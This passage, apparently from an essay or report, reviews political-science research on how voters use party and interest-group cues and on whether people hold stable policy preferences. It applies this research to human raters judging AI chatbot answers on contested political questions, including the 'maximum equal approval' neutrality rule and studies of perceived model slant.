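A knowledgeable source with every reason to be honest can still mislead people who assume that it always does what it usually does. American senators usually vote with their party, so a voter who knows a senator's party can guess most of the senator's votes. Dancey and Sheagley (2013), in *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, used a 2006 national survey to test whether people knew how their senators had voted on seven prominent issues. People interested in politics were the most likely to be right when a senator voted with the party, but also the most likely to be wrong when a senator voted against it.

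Suppose a senator votes with the party 90 times out of 100. An attentive voter who always assumes the party line gets those 90 votes right and the other 10 wrong. An inattentive voter who guesses at random gets about 45 of the 90 right and 5 of the 10. The attentive voter is far more accurate overall, but is wrong about all 10 votes that distinguish this senator from other party members.

People could avoid some of these errors by relying less on party when their senator often votes against it. *Heuristics in Context* predicts that constituents of loyal senators will use party as a guide more often than constituents of less loyal ones. But any adjustment people made was not enough to keep the attentive citizens in the 2006 survey from making these errors. *Inferences Made Easy* (Dancey and Sheagley 2016) also found that people know less about the positions of moderate senators. People whose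 senators often vote against the party have more trouble basing their opinion of the senator on how far they agree with those votes.

People also misjudge how reliable the party cue is. *Partisanship and Perceptions of Party-Line Voting in Congress* (Dancey and Sheagley, 2018) reports a 2014 survey in which people underestimated how often legislators from their own party voted the party line, even after reading that such voting was common. Their estimates for the other party were fairly accurate. A voter may therefore rely on party too much when judging a legislator who often breaks with it, or too little when judging one who usually votes with it.

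Pooling raters' judgments would not correct mistakes about exceptions, since everyone who follows the cue makes the same mistakes. Replacing uninterested raters with interested ones could make the pooled verdict on those items worse. If this carries over to AI answers, which is an inference, a developer who tested raters only on typical answers would overestimate how well they judge unusual ones. Ruth might be right to trust the consumer group on most insurance questions, but still get one measure wrong because the group's staff had misread the text.

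### Learning from someone better informed

Most people ask someone they know, as the Columbia researchers found in the 1940s, rather than consulting lobbying groups or paid experts. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) studied what happens to information as people pass it on. One experiment, modeled on the children's game of telephone, traced information about the economy from official reports to news articles and then to readers' own descriptions of those articles. In a second experiment, Carlson randomly assigned a nationally representative sample to read either a news article or another person's message about it.

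People who read a message could learn as much as those who read the article, but only if the message's writer knew more than they did and supported the same party. These requirements are close to two of the four conditions, knowledge of the subject and shared orientation. It is less clear why party should matter for facts about the economy, since a supporter of either party could report them accurately. Readers may have ignored accurate messages from the other side, or writers may have chosen facts that suited their own side. In the first case, Ruth could learn more by being less suspicious, while in the second her suspicion would be justified.

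In a 2019 summary for LSE, Carlson lists some limits of the study. It covered only the economy, a fairly dull topic, and readers could not ask the writer questions as they could in a conversation with a friend. Carlson warns that people tend to overestimate how much their peers know. This would make the result hard to use, since Ruth has to recognize that a friend is better informed before she can benefit from the friend's knowledge. Carlson's later book, *Through the Grapevine* (2024), reports that information becomes sparser, more biased and less accurate as it passes from the media through one person to another.

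### A panel of voters as the source

Ruth's friends may not know about insurance, and the experts may not share her values. Oregon has tried to create a source that both knows the subject and shares voters' values. For the Citizens' Initiative Review, which the state legislature authorized in 2009, organizers randomly select a group of about two dozen voters that resembles the state's electorate. The panelists spend several days studying a single ballot measure and questioning supporters, opponents and outside experts. They then write a short statement that the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every voter.

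John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues studied the first official panels, which met in 2010. One panel opposed, by a large majority, a measure to set longer minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. In a survey experiment, voters who read the panel's statement learned about the measure and became less likely to support it. The measure passed anyway. A good cue can change its readers' judgment without changing the result if too few voters read it.

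Panelists have less reason to mislead than a campaign does, because they gain little more from the result than other voters do. Their orientation is harder for Ruth to use, because a panel that resembles the whole state may not resemble her. She therefore needs to know how the panel divided. Suppose 21 of 24 panelists reject a premium ceiling after studying it, and orientation alone explains their disagreement. Ruth should then reject it too, unless she is among the eighth of the public most inclined toward ceilings. If the panel splits 13 to 11, its majority is a poor guide for anyone who is not near the middle. Ruth would learn more from a statement that gave the reasons on each side and described the people who found them convincing.

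Boudreau's results raise a doubt about how panelists become informed. They learn from rival experts, who may face no penalty for misleading them. But panelists have days to question those experts and compare their replies, which provides some check. They also know which side each advocate is on, unlike the subjects in Boudreau's experiment.

A developer could ask a similar panel to study a few contested AI answers and show its verdicts to other raters. The Oregon research makes this plausible but does not test it, since the panels judged ballot measures rather than pieces of text. Panels would also need several days per item, so they could cover only a tiny share of the answers that need rating.

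### How a novice can tell which expert to believe

Without a panel, Ruth has to choose for herself between the consumer group's forecast and the economist's. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one of two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert herself. He defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs on a subject and has the skill to answer new questions about it, so a reputation for expertise is not enough. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

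**The experts' arguments.** Ruth could compare the two sides' cases, but she could not tell whether most of the premises are true. Goldman calls such statements esoteric. She might still notice that the economist answers every point the group makes, while the group leaves his points unanswered. Goldman thinks this is only weak evidence that the economist knows more, since a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than he is. Someone rating a single AI answer has no debate to observe. She could ask the chatbot for objections and replies, but the same system would then write both sides, and it can write fluently whether or not it is right.

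**Agreement among other experts.** Ruth may be able to find out how many economists share each view. The number matters only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Suppose she starts out undecided, and each economist has an 80% chance of being right. One economist's opinion moves her to 80%. To find the effect of a second economist who agrees, she multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong).

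How sure Ruth should be when a second source agrees with the first depends on how often he copies the first. If he judges independently, he is 0.80 / 0.20, or 4, times as likely to agree when the first is right as when the first is wrong, and Ruth should be 94% sure. If he always copies the first, the ratio is 1 / 1, and she should stay at 80%. If he copies half the time and otherwise judges for himself, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.60, or 1.5, and she should be about 86% sure.

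Goldman concludes that a larger group of experts can deserve less weight than a smaller one whose members are more reliable and more independent. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion that depends on someone else's can sometimes add evidence. For example, an economist who copies a forecaster might add some if he compared several forecasters first, because his choice would then be evidence about the one he copied. A non-expert rater can easily count the names on an open letter, but usually can't see how the signers made up their minds.

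**Credentials and ratings from other experts** are easy to look up. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because a university awards degrees to people who have mastered what its own experts consider fundamental, so they are only as reliable as the field that grants them. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was much in doubt despite their many credentials. A doctorate in economics also wouldn't show that its holder had studied insurance.

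Ruth can often find out who pays an expert, and Goldman considers this one of the more accessible kinds of evidence. He cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, against only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have paid mainly for studies of their most promising drugs, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, a favorable conclusion in a company's study was weaker evidence than the same conclusion in an independent one.

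This evidence does not help Ruth much if both sides have something to gain, for example if the dispute brings in donations for the consumer group. It can also mislead her when funders hide their involvement, as insurers did in the 1988 campaign. A bias that affects a whole field is even harder for her to detect, because the experts she would ask share it.

Goldman thinks **track records** may be the best evidence. A novice can use them because anyone can eventually check some claims that only experts could judge at first. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Ruth could likewise compare what the economist predicted before other states imposed ceilings with what insurers then did. This test would be less decisive than the eclipse, since insurers leave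 states for many reasons.

A track record is more convincing when the expert had many possible answers to choose from. Someone guessing on yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five in a row right, so a few correct forecasts about whether insurers would leave are weak evidence of expertise. A mechanic who repeatedly finds the right repair among a hundred possible ones is very unlikely to be guessing. No track record can settle whether lower premiums are worth a smaller choice of insurers, because no later event will show that one answer was correct.

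Goldman admits that novices can seldom obtain track records when they need them. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate a witness. Goldman is more hopeful about using track records indirectly. If some experts have proved themselves, a novice has reason to trust the people they trained or recommend. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues for giving up on solving the problem.

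In the few minutes she has to rate an answer, Ruth could probably find the experts' credentials, their employers and roughly how many of them agree with each other. She probably couldn't find out how independent their opinions are or how accurate each expert has been. A developer has more time and could compile a record of a source's past forecasts and their outcomes for raters. Raters would then have to trust the developer's choice of forecasts, unless the developer published the complete list with dates so that others could check it.

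## Whether raters know their own policy preferences

Suppose Ruth finds two sources she can believe. The consumer group and the drivers' union both employ good economists and report honestly. They agree that a strict ceiling would save the average driver $200 a year and push a third of the insurers out of the state. Yet the union supports the ceiling and the consumer group opposes it, because they weigh the two effects differently. To decide which to follow, Ruth has to know whether $200 a year is worth more to her than a wider choice of insurers, and she can't settle that by learning more about insurance.

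Ruth also needs to know what she wants in order to monitor a source after choosing it. Say the consumer group takes money from a large insurer and begins to support exemptions that suit its donor. Ruth can become suspicious without understanding the legal wording, but only if she notices that the group's advice now works against what she wants. If she has no view of her own, each new recommendation will look as good as the last. In the earlier model, Ruth lost only a few matches by mistaking her own position, but there she had a position, and the source's position never changed.

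### Goals, policy preferences and verdicts

Ruth's goal is cheaper insurance, and a full description of that goal would include how much choice she would give up to save a given amount. Her policy preference is that the state should cap premiums. Her verdict is the rating she gives the chatbot's answer. She could be sure of any one of these and unsure of the others.

Ruth needs a belief about consequences to get from her goal to a policy preference. If a cap would lead insurers to drop drivers with old cars like hers, her wish for cheap insurance is a reason to oppose the cap. She then needs to know what the text favors and whether its claims are true to get from her policy preference to a verdict.

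A cue can fill either gap. The consumer group can endorse the measure, which lets Ruth know that a cap suits people who want what she wants, or it can endorse an answer, which gives her the verdict directly. But Ruth must already have a goal, because she uses it to decide whose cues to follow. If somebody persuaded her to care more about choice and less about price, her goal would change, and it would then make sense to compare her with a different informed rater.

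People seem to change their policy preferences on advice while keeping their goals. *Information, partisanship, and preferences in a pandemic* describes an experiment in which some Americans read a recommendation from the American Academy of Pediatrics and others read about record COVID-19 case numbers. Those who read the recommendation were nearly 15 percentage points more likely to support in-person schooling. They presumably cared about children and infection as much as before, and changed their minds about which policy was best. But the comparison group had just read alarming news, which may account for part of the gap. Those who read the recommendation were also 10 points more likely to support opening indoor bars. Pediatricians' advice has little to do with bars, so some readers may have concluded only that the virus was less dangerous than they had feared.

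### The circularity objection

If Ruth takes her policy preference from the consumer group, she will agree with the group about the cap whatever position it takes. A researcher who compares her vote with her stated preference, as Burnett and colleagues did in San Diego, will find that the two match. They would also have matched if an insurer had bribed the group to take the opposite position. Her agreement with the group therefore does not show that she judged the cap as she would have if she had been informed.

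Ruth has the same problem when she tries to check the group herself. Suppose she compares its positions with her own on five insurance questions. A like-minded group would agree with her on each question 90% of the time, and a group with other aims 50% of the time. If the group agrees with her on all five, the odds that it is like-minded rise by a factor of

(0.90 / 0.50)⁵ ≈ 19.

But if she got all five views from the group, either kind of group would be certain to agree with her, so the factor is 1. It is also 1 if she answered at random, since either kind would then agree with her half the time. Her preferences can help her detect a bad source only if she neither took them from that source nor made them up on the spot.

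One reply is that a borrowed policy preference may still serve a goal that is Ruth's own. A patient who wants a particular drug because her doctor recommended it has borrowed that preference, but not her wish to get well. If Ruth would stop supporting the cap on learning that it would raise her premium, her support still depends on her own goal. The objection applies if she would switch sides whenever the group did, even if the facts stayed the same. An experiment could test this by changing who supports the policy while holding the facts constant, and then changing the facts while holding the supporters constant.

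Researchers can also record people's preferences before showing them a cue. *Can low-cost, scalable, online interventions increase youth informed political participation* reports an experiment in which young Moroccans learned how far each of the main parties stood from their own policy preferences. Those whose favorite party was not the closest became more likely to switch to a closer one. Most of the effect came from people who had already ranked the closest party second. Among them, voting for the original favorite fell by about 20 percentage points. This suggests that some people's preferences are firm enough to make them change cue-givers, at least when they already like the better one.

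A policy preference recorded in advance is an imperfect benchmark. Ruth may have picked it up from the same group years ago. It may also rest on a mistake, in which case a good cue should change it. Barbieri's measure has the same problem. Recording her goal instead would not show where she got it, but it would avoid this second problem, because new facts about insurers do not change how much she would pay for a wider choice.

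### How many people have settled views

In a study published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when coin flips would have produced 10 in 20. Suppose everyone either has a fixed view or answers at random. If *s* is the share with fixed views, then

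*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.65,

which makes *s* 30%.

Converse divided people so sharply because their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers would have been the better predictor. A mixture of fixed and random answers would produce this pattern, and it fitted almost exactly for one question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Fewer than 20% of people had a fixed view on that question. The other questions fitted less well, probably because a few people had really changed their minds.

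People's party loyalties were much steadier than their views on any policy. Converse found this ironic, since a party is supposed to be a means of getting policies enacted. It implies that many voters were more sure which party to follow than which policies they wanted from it.

Critics blamed changes in people's answers on vague questions. They argued that a person with a fixed view may answer a vague question differently on different days, so averaging several answers should reveal the view. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tested this explanation with repeated surveys from the United States and Britain. They separated people who knew which party or candidate was on which side of an issue from people who did not. People counted as knowing only if they placed the two parties or candidates in the right order on the issue in both interviews.

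The table shows their results for Americans interviewed in 1972 and 1976 about four economic policies, such as government health insurance and higher taxes on the rich. The correlation compares each person's average position across the four policies in 1972 with their average in 1976. It would be 1 if the earlier position perfectly predicted the later one and 0 if it didn't predict it at all.

| Issues on which the person placed the candidates correctly | Share of people | Correlation, 1972 to 1976 |
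|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.36 |
| One | 25% | 0.55 |
| Two | 13% | 0.54 |
| Three | 20% | 0.79 |
| Four | 8% | 0.88 |

Across all the surveys with four such questions, the correlation averaged 0.34 for people who placed the parties or candidates correctly on none of the issues and 0.82 for people who did so on all four. Averaging more questions made the views of knowledgeable people look steadier, but it made little difference for people who knew none of the positions. If vague questions had been the main problem, averaging should have made both groups' views look steadier.

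On most issues, people who knew where their party stood but disagreed with it in the first interview also had unstable views. Abortion and marijuana were among the exceptions. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a given issue.

Even this figure may overstate how many people have a preference they could use to check a source. Someone who copies a party whose position never changes will also give the same answer every time. The surveys cannot distinguish such a person from one who chose the party because of the issue, and Freeder and colleagues do not claim that they can.

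A defender of cue-taking could answer that Ruth needs a steady goal, which people can have while wavering over policies. Someone who has always wanted less unemployment might be unsure whether government job guarantees would reduce it. This is a fair point about questions on job guarantees, but Freeder and colleagues mention evidence that people's broad political outlooks are less stable than their views on particular policies, which is the opposite of what the defender needs. Ruth's wish for a lower insurance bill is more concrete than a broad outlook, so it may be steadier, but these surveys did not ask about anything like it.

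*Static stability and evolving constraint* gives a much more favorable picture. In surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, it finds surprisingly stable preferences in many policy areas, among both unsophisticated and sophisticated people. Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in method. The paper uses a statistical model to estimate an underlying attitude from several answers and sets aside the remaining variation. Freeder and colleagues object to such corrections because they remove random answers whatever the cause, including answers from people who have no view. The paper also divides people by general sophistication, which Freeder and colleagues found to be a poor proxy for knowing the parties' positions.

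Both results could be right if people consistently lean left or right on economic questions overall but answer any single question rather haphazardly. Ruth has to judge one text about one measure, though, and she might not know from her general leaning whether she wants a cap.

The share of people with settled views may also have grown since the surveys that Freeder and colleagues used, most of which date from before 2002. According to Coppock and Green (2022), several studies have found that people's opinions on different policies fit together more closely now than in Converse's day, though still more loosely than politicians' opinions. A 2023 study described by Michigan State University found that ideological identity predicted stable positions on issues, while strength of party attachment predicted them in the Netherlands but not in the United States. The American result does not contradict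 Freeder and colleagues, because they measured whether people knew and shared their party's position, and a devoted supporter may not do both.

### Voters who adopt their candidate's views

If Ruth and her favorite candidate both support a cap, a single survey cannot show whether she chose him for his position or took the position from him, but interviewing her several times can. If she chose him for his position, her view before the campaign should predict whether she later changes her vote. If she took the position from him, her early choice of candidate should predict whether she later changes her view.

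Gabriel Lenz, a political scientist who also worked on the study of stable views, compared these possibilities using repeated interviews from several countries. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), he found that voters rarely moved to the politician who agreed with them, even when an issue became prominent. More often they picked a politician first and then adopted that politician's policies. His earlier article, *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009), reexamined four cases in which campaigns or news coverage had seemingly made an issue matter more to voters. The alternative explanation, given in the title, is that people learned the candidates' positions and changed their own opinions.

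These findings are a bigger problem for the theory of cue-taking than random answers are. Lenz thinks voters usually choose a candidate for some reason other than policy, such as the state of the economy in an election year. A growing economy is no evidence that the president shares Ruth's orientation on insurance, so if she adopts the president's view of premium caps, she is following a source she did not choose for guidance on insurance. She would have better reason to follow the consumer group if she chose it because it campaigns for lower premiums. Lenz's evidence is about politicians, so it does not show how often people choose interest groups for their policies.

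People follow their party only to a limited extent. They cannot adopt a position they have never heard of, and in a poll that Lenz described in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, only about 60% of Americans knew that Barack Obama and the Democrats were more favorable to abortion rights than Mitt Romney and the Republicans. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* surveyed the same people twice and found that party cues moved them less on issues they had earlier called important, especially when a party departed from its usual ideology. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three survey experiments that people followed their party considerably less when they read that lobbyists and donors had influenced its position. These findings conflict with the circularity objection's assumption that people agree with their party whatever it says.

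Like shared mistakes, preferences that raters borrow from the same source can distort a pooled verdict more than random ones. Suppose 21 of 30 raters with settled preferences favor an answer. If another 70 raters choose at random whether to favor it, about 56 of the 100 will. If those 70 all follow a source that rejects it, only 21 will.

### When values and facts outweigh the source

Experiments can address the circularity objection by changing who supports a policy while keeping the policy the same. Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs in food, suited such an experiment because the American parties had taken no clear stand on it. In *Who Toes the Party Line?* (Kam 2005), 309 students read an article about a proposal to ban it. In one version the Democrats proposed the ban and the Republicans opposed it, in another the parties switched sides, and a third named no party. All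 three versions gave the same arguments for and against the ban.

Kam measured political awareness by asking which offices four public figures held. Kam measured trust in science, the value most relevant to irradiation, with four statements, including one that science makes life change too fast. The table gives the estimated chance that students with a party preference would support the ban.

| Students | Own party proposed the ban | Other party proposed the ban |
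|---|---|---|
| Least aware, low trust in science | 61% | 19% |
| Most aware, low trust in science | 81% | 79% |
| Most aware, high trust in science | 19% | 17% |

The most aware students followed their attitude to science and paid almost no attention to the parties. The least aware followed their party, and their trust in science made no detectable difference.

If we treat the most aware students as informed raters, the experiment tests whether a cue leads people to the verdict of an informed rater who shares their values. Among students with little trust in science, the least aware were 20 points from the most aware when their own party proposed the ban, and 60 points away when the other party did. So the cue brought the least aware close to the informed verdict only when their party took the side that their distrust of science favored. The experiment assigned the parties' sides at random,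 but real parties do not choose sides that way, and a party that reliably shared its supporters' values would mislead them less often.

The results rest on only 247 students, because Kam left out those who favored neither party. The party's influence declined as awareness rose, but the decline was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Kam asked about trust in science after the students had read the article, although a check found no sign that the parties named in it had affected their answers. Some students may have judged the ban by a value the study did not measure, such as caution about food.

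Bullock (2007) disagrees with Kam about well-informed people. In three experiments on representative national samples, party cues affected even the extremely well informed. But the cues had less effect the more people knew about the policy, and often had much less effect than changes in the information about the policy. Bullock (2011) reports similar results from two experiments, in which people who received information about a policy responded to that information at least as strongly as to the parties' positions.

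The designs explain part of the disagreement because they involve different kinds of knowledge. Kam sorted students by what they already knew about politics and gave them all the same arguments, while Bullock varied how much people learned about the policy. Someone who can name the chief justice may know nothing about irradiation, and people don't need that kind of political knowledge to follow a clear explanation of it. The designs do not explain why well-informed people followed party cues in Bullock's experiments but not in Kam's. Kam's small student sample and single obscure issue are reasons to put more weight on Bullock's answer.

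*Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* (Chong and Mullinix, 2019) found that people relied more on a policy's details than on party cues when they could easily tell whether the policy was liberal or conservative. When they could not, information made the most difference if it showed which values were at stake and who would gain or lose. Chong and Mullinix's summary for LSE (2019) gives the example of Democrats who would support either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which their party endorsed, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of poor people's income than of rich people's.

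The tax example bears on both sides of the circularity dispute. These Democrats seem to have cared all along about who pays, so they had a goal of their own. But even with that goal, their party could have led them to support either tax until they learned how the taxes worked. They needed a single fact to connect the goal to the policy. Similarly, Ruth may be sure that she wants cheaper insurance and still accept whatever the consumer group says about a cap, until she learns what a cap would do to her own premium.

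Kam thought politically aware people relied less on parties because they put more effort into thinking about politics. But Kam's measure of how much students enjoyed thinking in general did not predict who followed the party. The measure had only two questions and was not very reliable, so this was weak evidence against the idea. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested effort and information directly in two large experiments. They found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not.

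If the same is true of AI ratings, which is an inference, telling raters to take their time and think carefully will not make them less dependent on a trusted source, but giving them a short account of what the policy does might. The benefit could vary by topic. *Policy over party*, a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, which supports McKay's research, reports that the effect in these experiments differed between issues.

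The summary also raises the possibility that some people used the information as a new clue to what their own group would favor. Ruth might read that a cap would cut insurers' profits, conclude that people like her support caps, and approve. The party label would then matter less to her, but she would still be guessing at her side's position instead of judging the cap by her own goal. An experiment could distinguish these two uses of information by giving people facts that bear on their goals without suggesting a side, such as how a cap would treat cars more than ten years old.

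Outside the laboratory, party cues may influence opinion less than some of these experiments suggest. PoliSciData describes experiments in which 12,177 Americans read 70 real news articles with references to parties left in or removed. The references had mostly modest effects on opinion. Interest groups may have even less influence. *How interest groups influence public opinion* tested cues from prominent business associations and citizen groups on TTIP, a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. When people read the same argument, it made no significant difference which group they thought had made it. The arguments had larger effects.

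An AI answer is full of arguments, so these findings raise a version of the circularity objection that does not apply to voting studies. If Ruth has no settled view about premium caps, a persuasive answer may give her one, and she may then approve of the answer because it agrees with the view it gave her. None of these experiments tested this, but a developer could guard against it by asking raters, before they see any answer, what they would give up for a lower premium.

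## Rating AI answers to contested political questions

Two people can agree about everything a premium cap would do and still disagree about whether to have one. Rating an AI answer to such a question is the closest AI counterpart to voting, because no single verdict is right for everyone. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that these questions have no ground truth against which to measure an answer's bias. Ruth can still make a mistake, so her ratings are still compared with those of an informed rater who shares her orientation.

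If a developer settled disagreements between raters by counting ratings the way an election counts votes, the larger side could get the answers it liked and the smaller side would have to put up with them.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed another rule, under which a chatbot should by default choose from the answers that both sides approve of equally and give the one with the highest approval. In this first version, approving of an answer meant saying that it fairly included one's own view, even if one disagreed with parts of it. Stray presents the rule as a numerical form of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors try to describe a dispute so that all the main participants accept how their own position is described.

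Stray and colleagues later gave the rule a formula. Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the average approval, from 0 to 1, that the two sides give to an answer *y*. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, *P*, if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answer of maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

*y*\* = arg min over *y* in *P* of |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|.

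The averages below come from their study of 20 issues. We can treat each row as a single answer to see how the formula works.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | yes |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | no |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | yes |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | no |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | no |
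| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | yes |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | yes |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | yes |

The balanced answer wins because the gap between the two sides' ratings is only 0.01. Grok's answer has an equally small gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides rated the balanced answer 0.08 higher. If the winner didn't have to be on the frontier, an answer that everybody hated equally would count as ideal.

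Simple averaging would also choose the balanced answer if the two sides supplied equal numbers of raters. But if more than about 73% of the raters came from the liberal side, GPT's default answer would have the higher average. Maximum equal approval gives the same result whatever the mix, as long as each side has enough raters for a reliable average.

The frontier slopes downward, so it can cross the line of equal approval only once. But a limited set of answers may include none exactly on that line, and which answer counts as most balanced can then depend on how balance is measured. Suppose the two sides give one answer approval scores of 0.70 and 0.60, and another 0.55 and 0.62. The second has the smaller gap, but the first has higher approval from its less satisfied side. Stray and colleagues tried three measures of balance and found that which one they used made little difference to their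 results.

### What people on both sides approved of

Stray and colleagues used ten questions on each issue, nearly all from real Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all, each limited to 150 words. For each question, five answers were the default responses of different models. GPT wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants read the answers without knowing which model had written them.

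Every issue had at least one kind of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answers averaged 0.68 from the conservative side and 0.69 from the liberal side. A score of 0.75 means "agree", not that 75% of people approved, so the typical reaction was mild approval.

Each side rated the balanced answers about 0.06 lower, or roughly 8%, than answers that argued only its own case. Balanced answers had the maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. If the sides were equal in size, about 93 people from each side read each kind of answer on a given issue, so a gap of a few points on one issue could be due to chance. The averages over all 20 issues are much more reliable.

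People with strong views tend to think that even-handed news coverage is biased against them, which researchers call the hostile media effect. Stray warned in 2025 that on a question as divisive as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best answer might win only 20% approval from each side. The 2026 results were better, although the study did not include that question. Participants gave very low scores to 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones.

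Some participants were hostile to balanced answers. One wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answers than for answers on their own side, and on police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all.

This hostility complicates any comparison with informed raters. If people who know an issue well also tend to feel strongly about it, they may like a balanced answer less than Ruth does even when they find nothing wrong with it. A researcher would need to measure both knowledge and strength of feeling to separate their effects.

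The participants also rated whether each answer was fair. On average, they rated an answer that argued only their own side at least as fair as one that presented both sides, with a difference of no more than 2%. All seven ratings rose and fell together, and Stray and colleagues conclude that the questions measure one underlying attitude, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval". If Ruth gives an answer a high fairness score, a developer therefore cannot assume that she checked whether it left out the other side's case.

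### Why sides depend on the issue

Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue rather than by ideology. Most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers on the four issues they saw. Views on labor unions and the death penalty had especially little to do with the general split between liberals and conservatives.

Grouping raters by ideology can hide a slanted answer. Suppose half of liberals and half of conservatives approve of unions. An answer that praises unions gets a rating of 0.75 from people who approve of them and 0.45 from people who do not. Liberals and conservatives would both give it an average of 0.60, so it would look balanced. Grouping raters by their position on unions would reveal the 0.30 gap.

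Position on an issue is also closer than party to what matters for Ruth, but it is a policy preference, not an orientation. She may have borrowed it from the consumer group, as in the circularity objection, or she may support the cap only because she doesn't know what it would do to drivers with old cars. In the second case, an informed rater with her orientation would oppose it. The question about position also offered two sides, so it could place someone with no settled view among people who had thought about the issue for years.

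The right number of sides is not obvious either. Drivers with old cars and insurance shareholders might oppose a cap for unrelated reasons, and an answer could satisfy one group while ignoring the other. Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides from survey data, using a method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group above a certain size, which would be a quarter of the population if there were four sides.

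### Which way people think an answer leans

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans about political slant rather than approval. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), participants compared anonymous answers from 24 models head to head on 30 political issues and made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

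*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. People perceived the largest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral.

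Democrats mostly agreed with Republicans about the direction, so party loyalty cannot explain the whole result. In the earlier model with two answers on a line, Ruth needed to know which answer was farther left, and these results suggest that many raters can tell. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) likewise found that people largely agree on how left-wing or right-wing a political statement is, whoever makes it. But Ruth can know the direction without knowing whether an answer goes too far for her or whether its claims are true.

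An answer can score low for slant and still be unhelpful or false. A chatbot that refused to discuss premium caps would favor neither side but wouldn't help anyone, which Stray and colleagues give as a reason to measure approval instead of slant. Hall acknowledges that people may see a false answer as neutral or a true one as biased.

The two studies seem to disagree about which answers people prefer. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the quality of answers much higher when evaluators had scored them as unslanted. Stray and colleagues found that people slightly preferred answers on their own side. This may be partly because people seldom notice a slant they share, as the fairness ratings suggest, so some of Hall's unslanted answers could have been ones that raters simply agreed with. The studies also used different material. Stray and colleagues had GPT argue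 for one side, while Westwood and colleagues mostly tested models' default answers.

When Westwood and colleagues instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less bias in the answers and thought they were better. Both studies therefore give developers a reason to present more than one side, but they do not show whether better-informed people would have wanted the same answers.

### The missing comparison with informed raters

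Stray and colleagues recorded participants' age, sex, ethnicity, employment and student status, but did not test their political knowledge or give them an outside verdict on the answers. Harrison and Hall describe the slant study's results by party. They do not compare raters by knowledge or mention a trusted source's verdict. A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that compared informed with uninformed raters on the same side of an issue, or that showed raters a trusted source's verdict on a contested political answer, though it may have missed some.

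The participants had about 12 minutes to read four answers, give 28 ratings and write four comments, and they earned $2.25 or $3.00. Few would have had time to look anything up, so they were judging the text with what they already knew.

An experiment could fill the gap. Researchers would ask people whether they support a premium cap, then randomly divide the supporters into three groups and show them all the chatbot's answer. One group would also read a thorough briefing on what caps had done elsewhere, another would also see the consumer group's verdict on the answer, and the third would see nothing else. Suppose approval of the answer was 0.70 in the third group, 0.45 in the briefed group and 0.50 in the group that saw the verdict. The verdict would have closed 0.20 of the 0.25 difference between uninformed and informed approval.

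The researchers should keep everyone in their original group, even if the briefing turned some supporters against the cap. Those people would still have the orientation they began with, and an informed verdict includes such changes of mind. To test whether each rater's judgment matches the one they would make if informed, the researchers could also brief the other groups afterward and ask them to rate the answer again, much as Lau and Redlawsk did with voters.

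### Names and labels as cues

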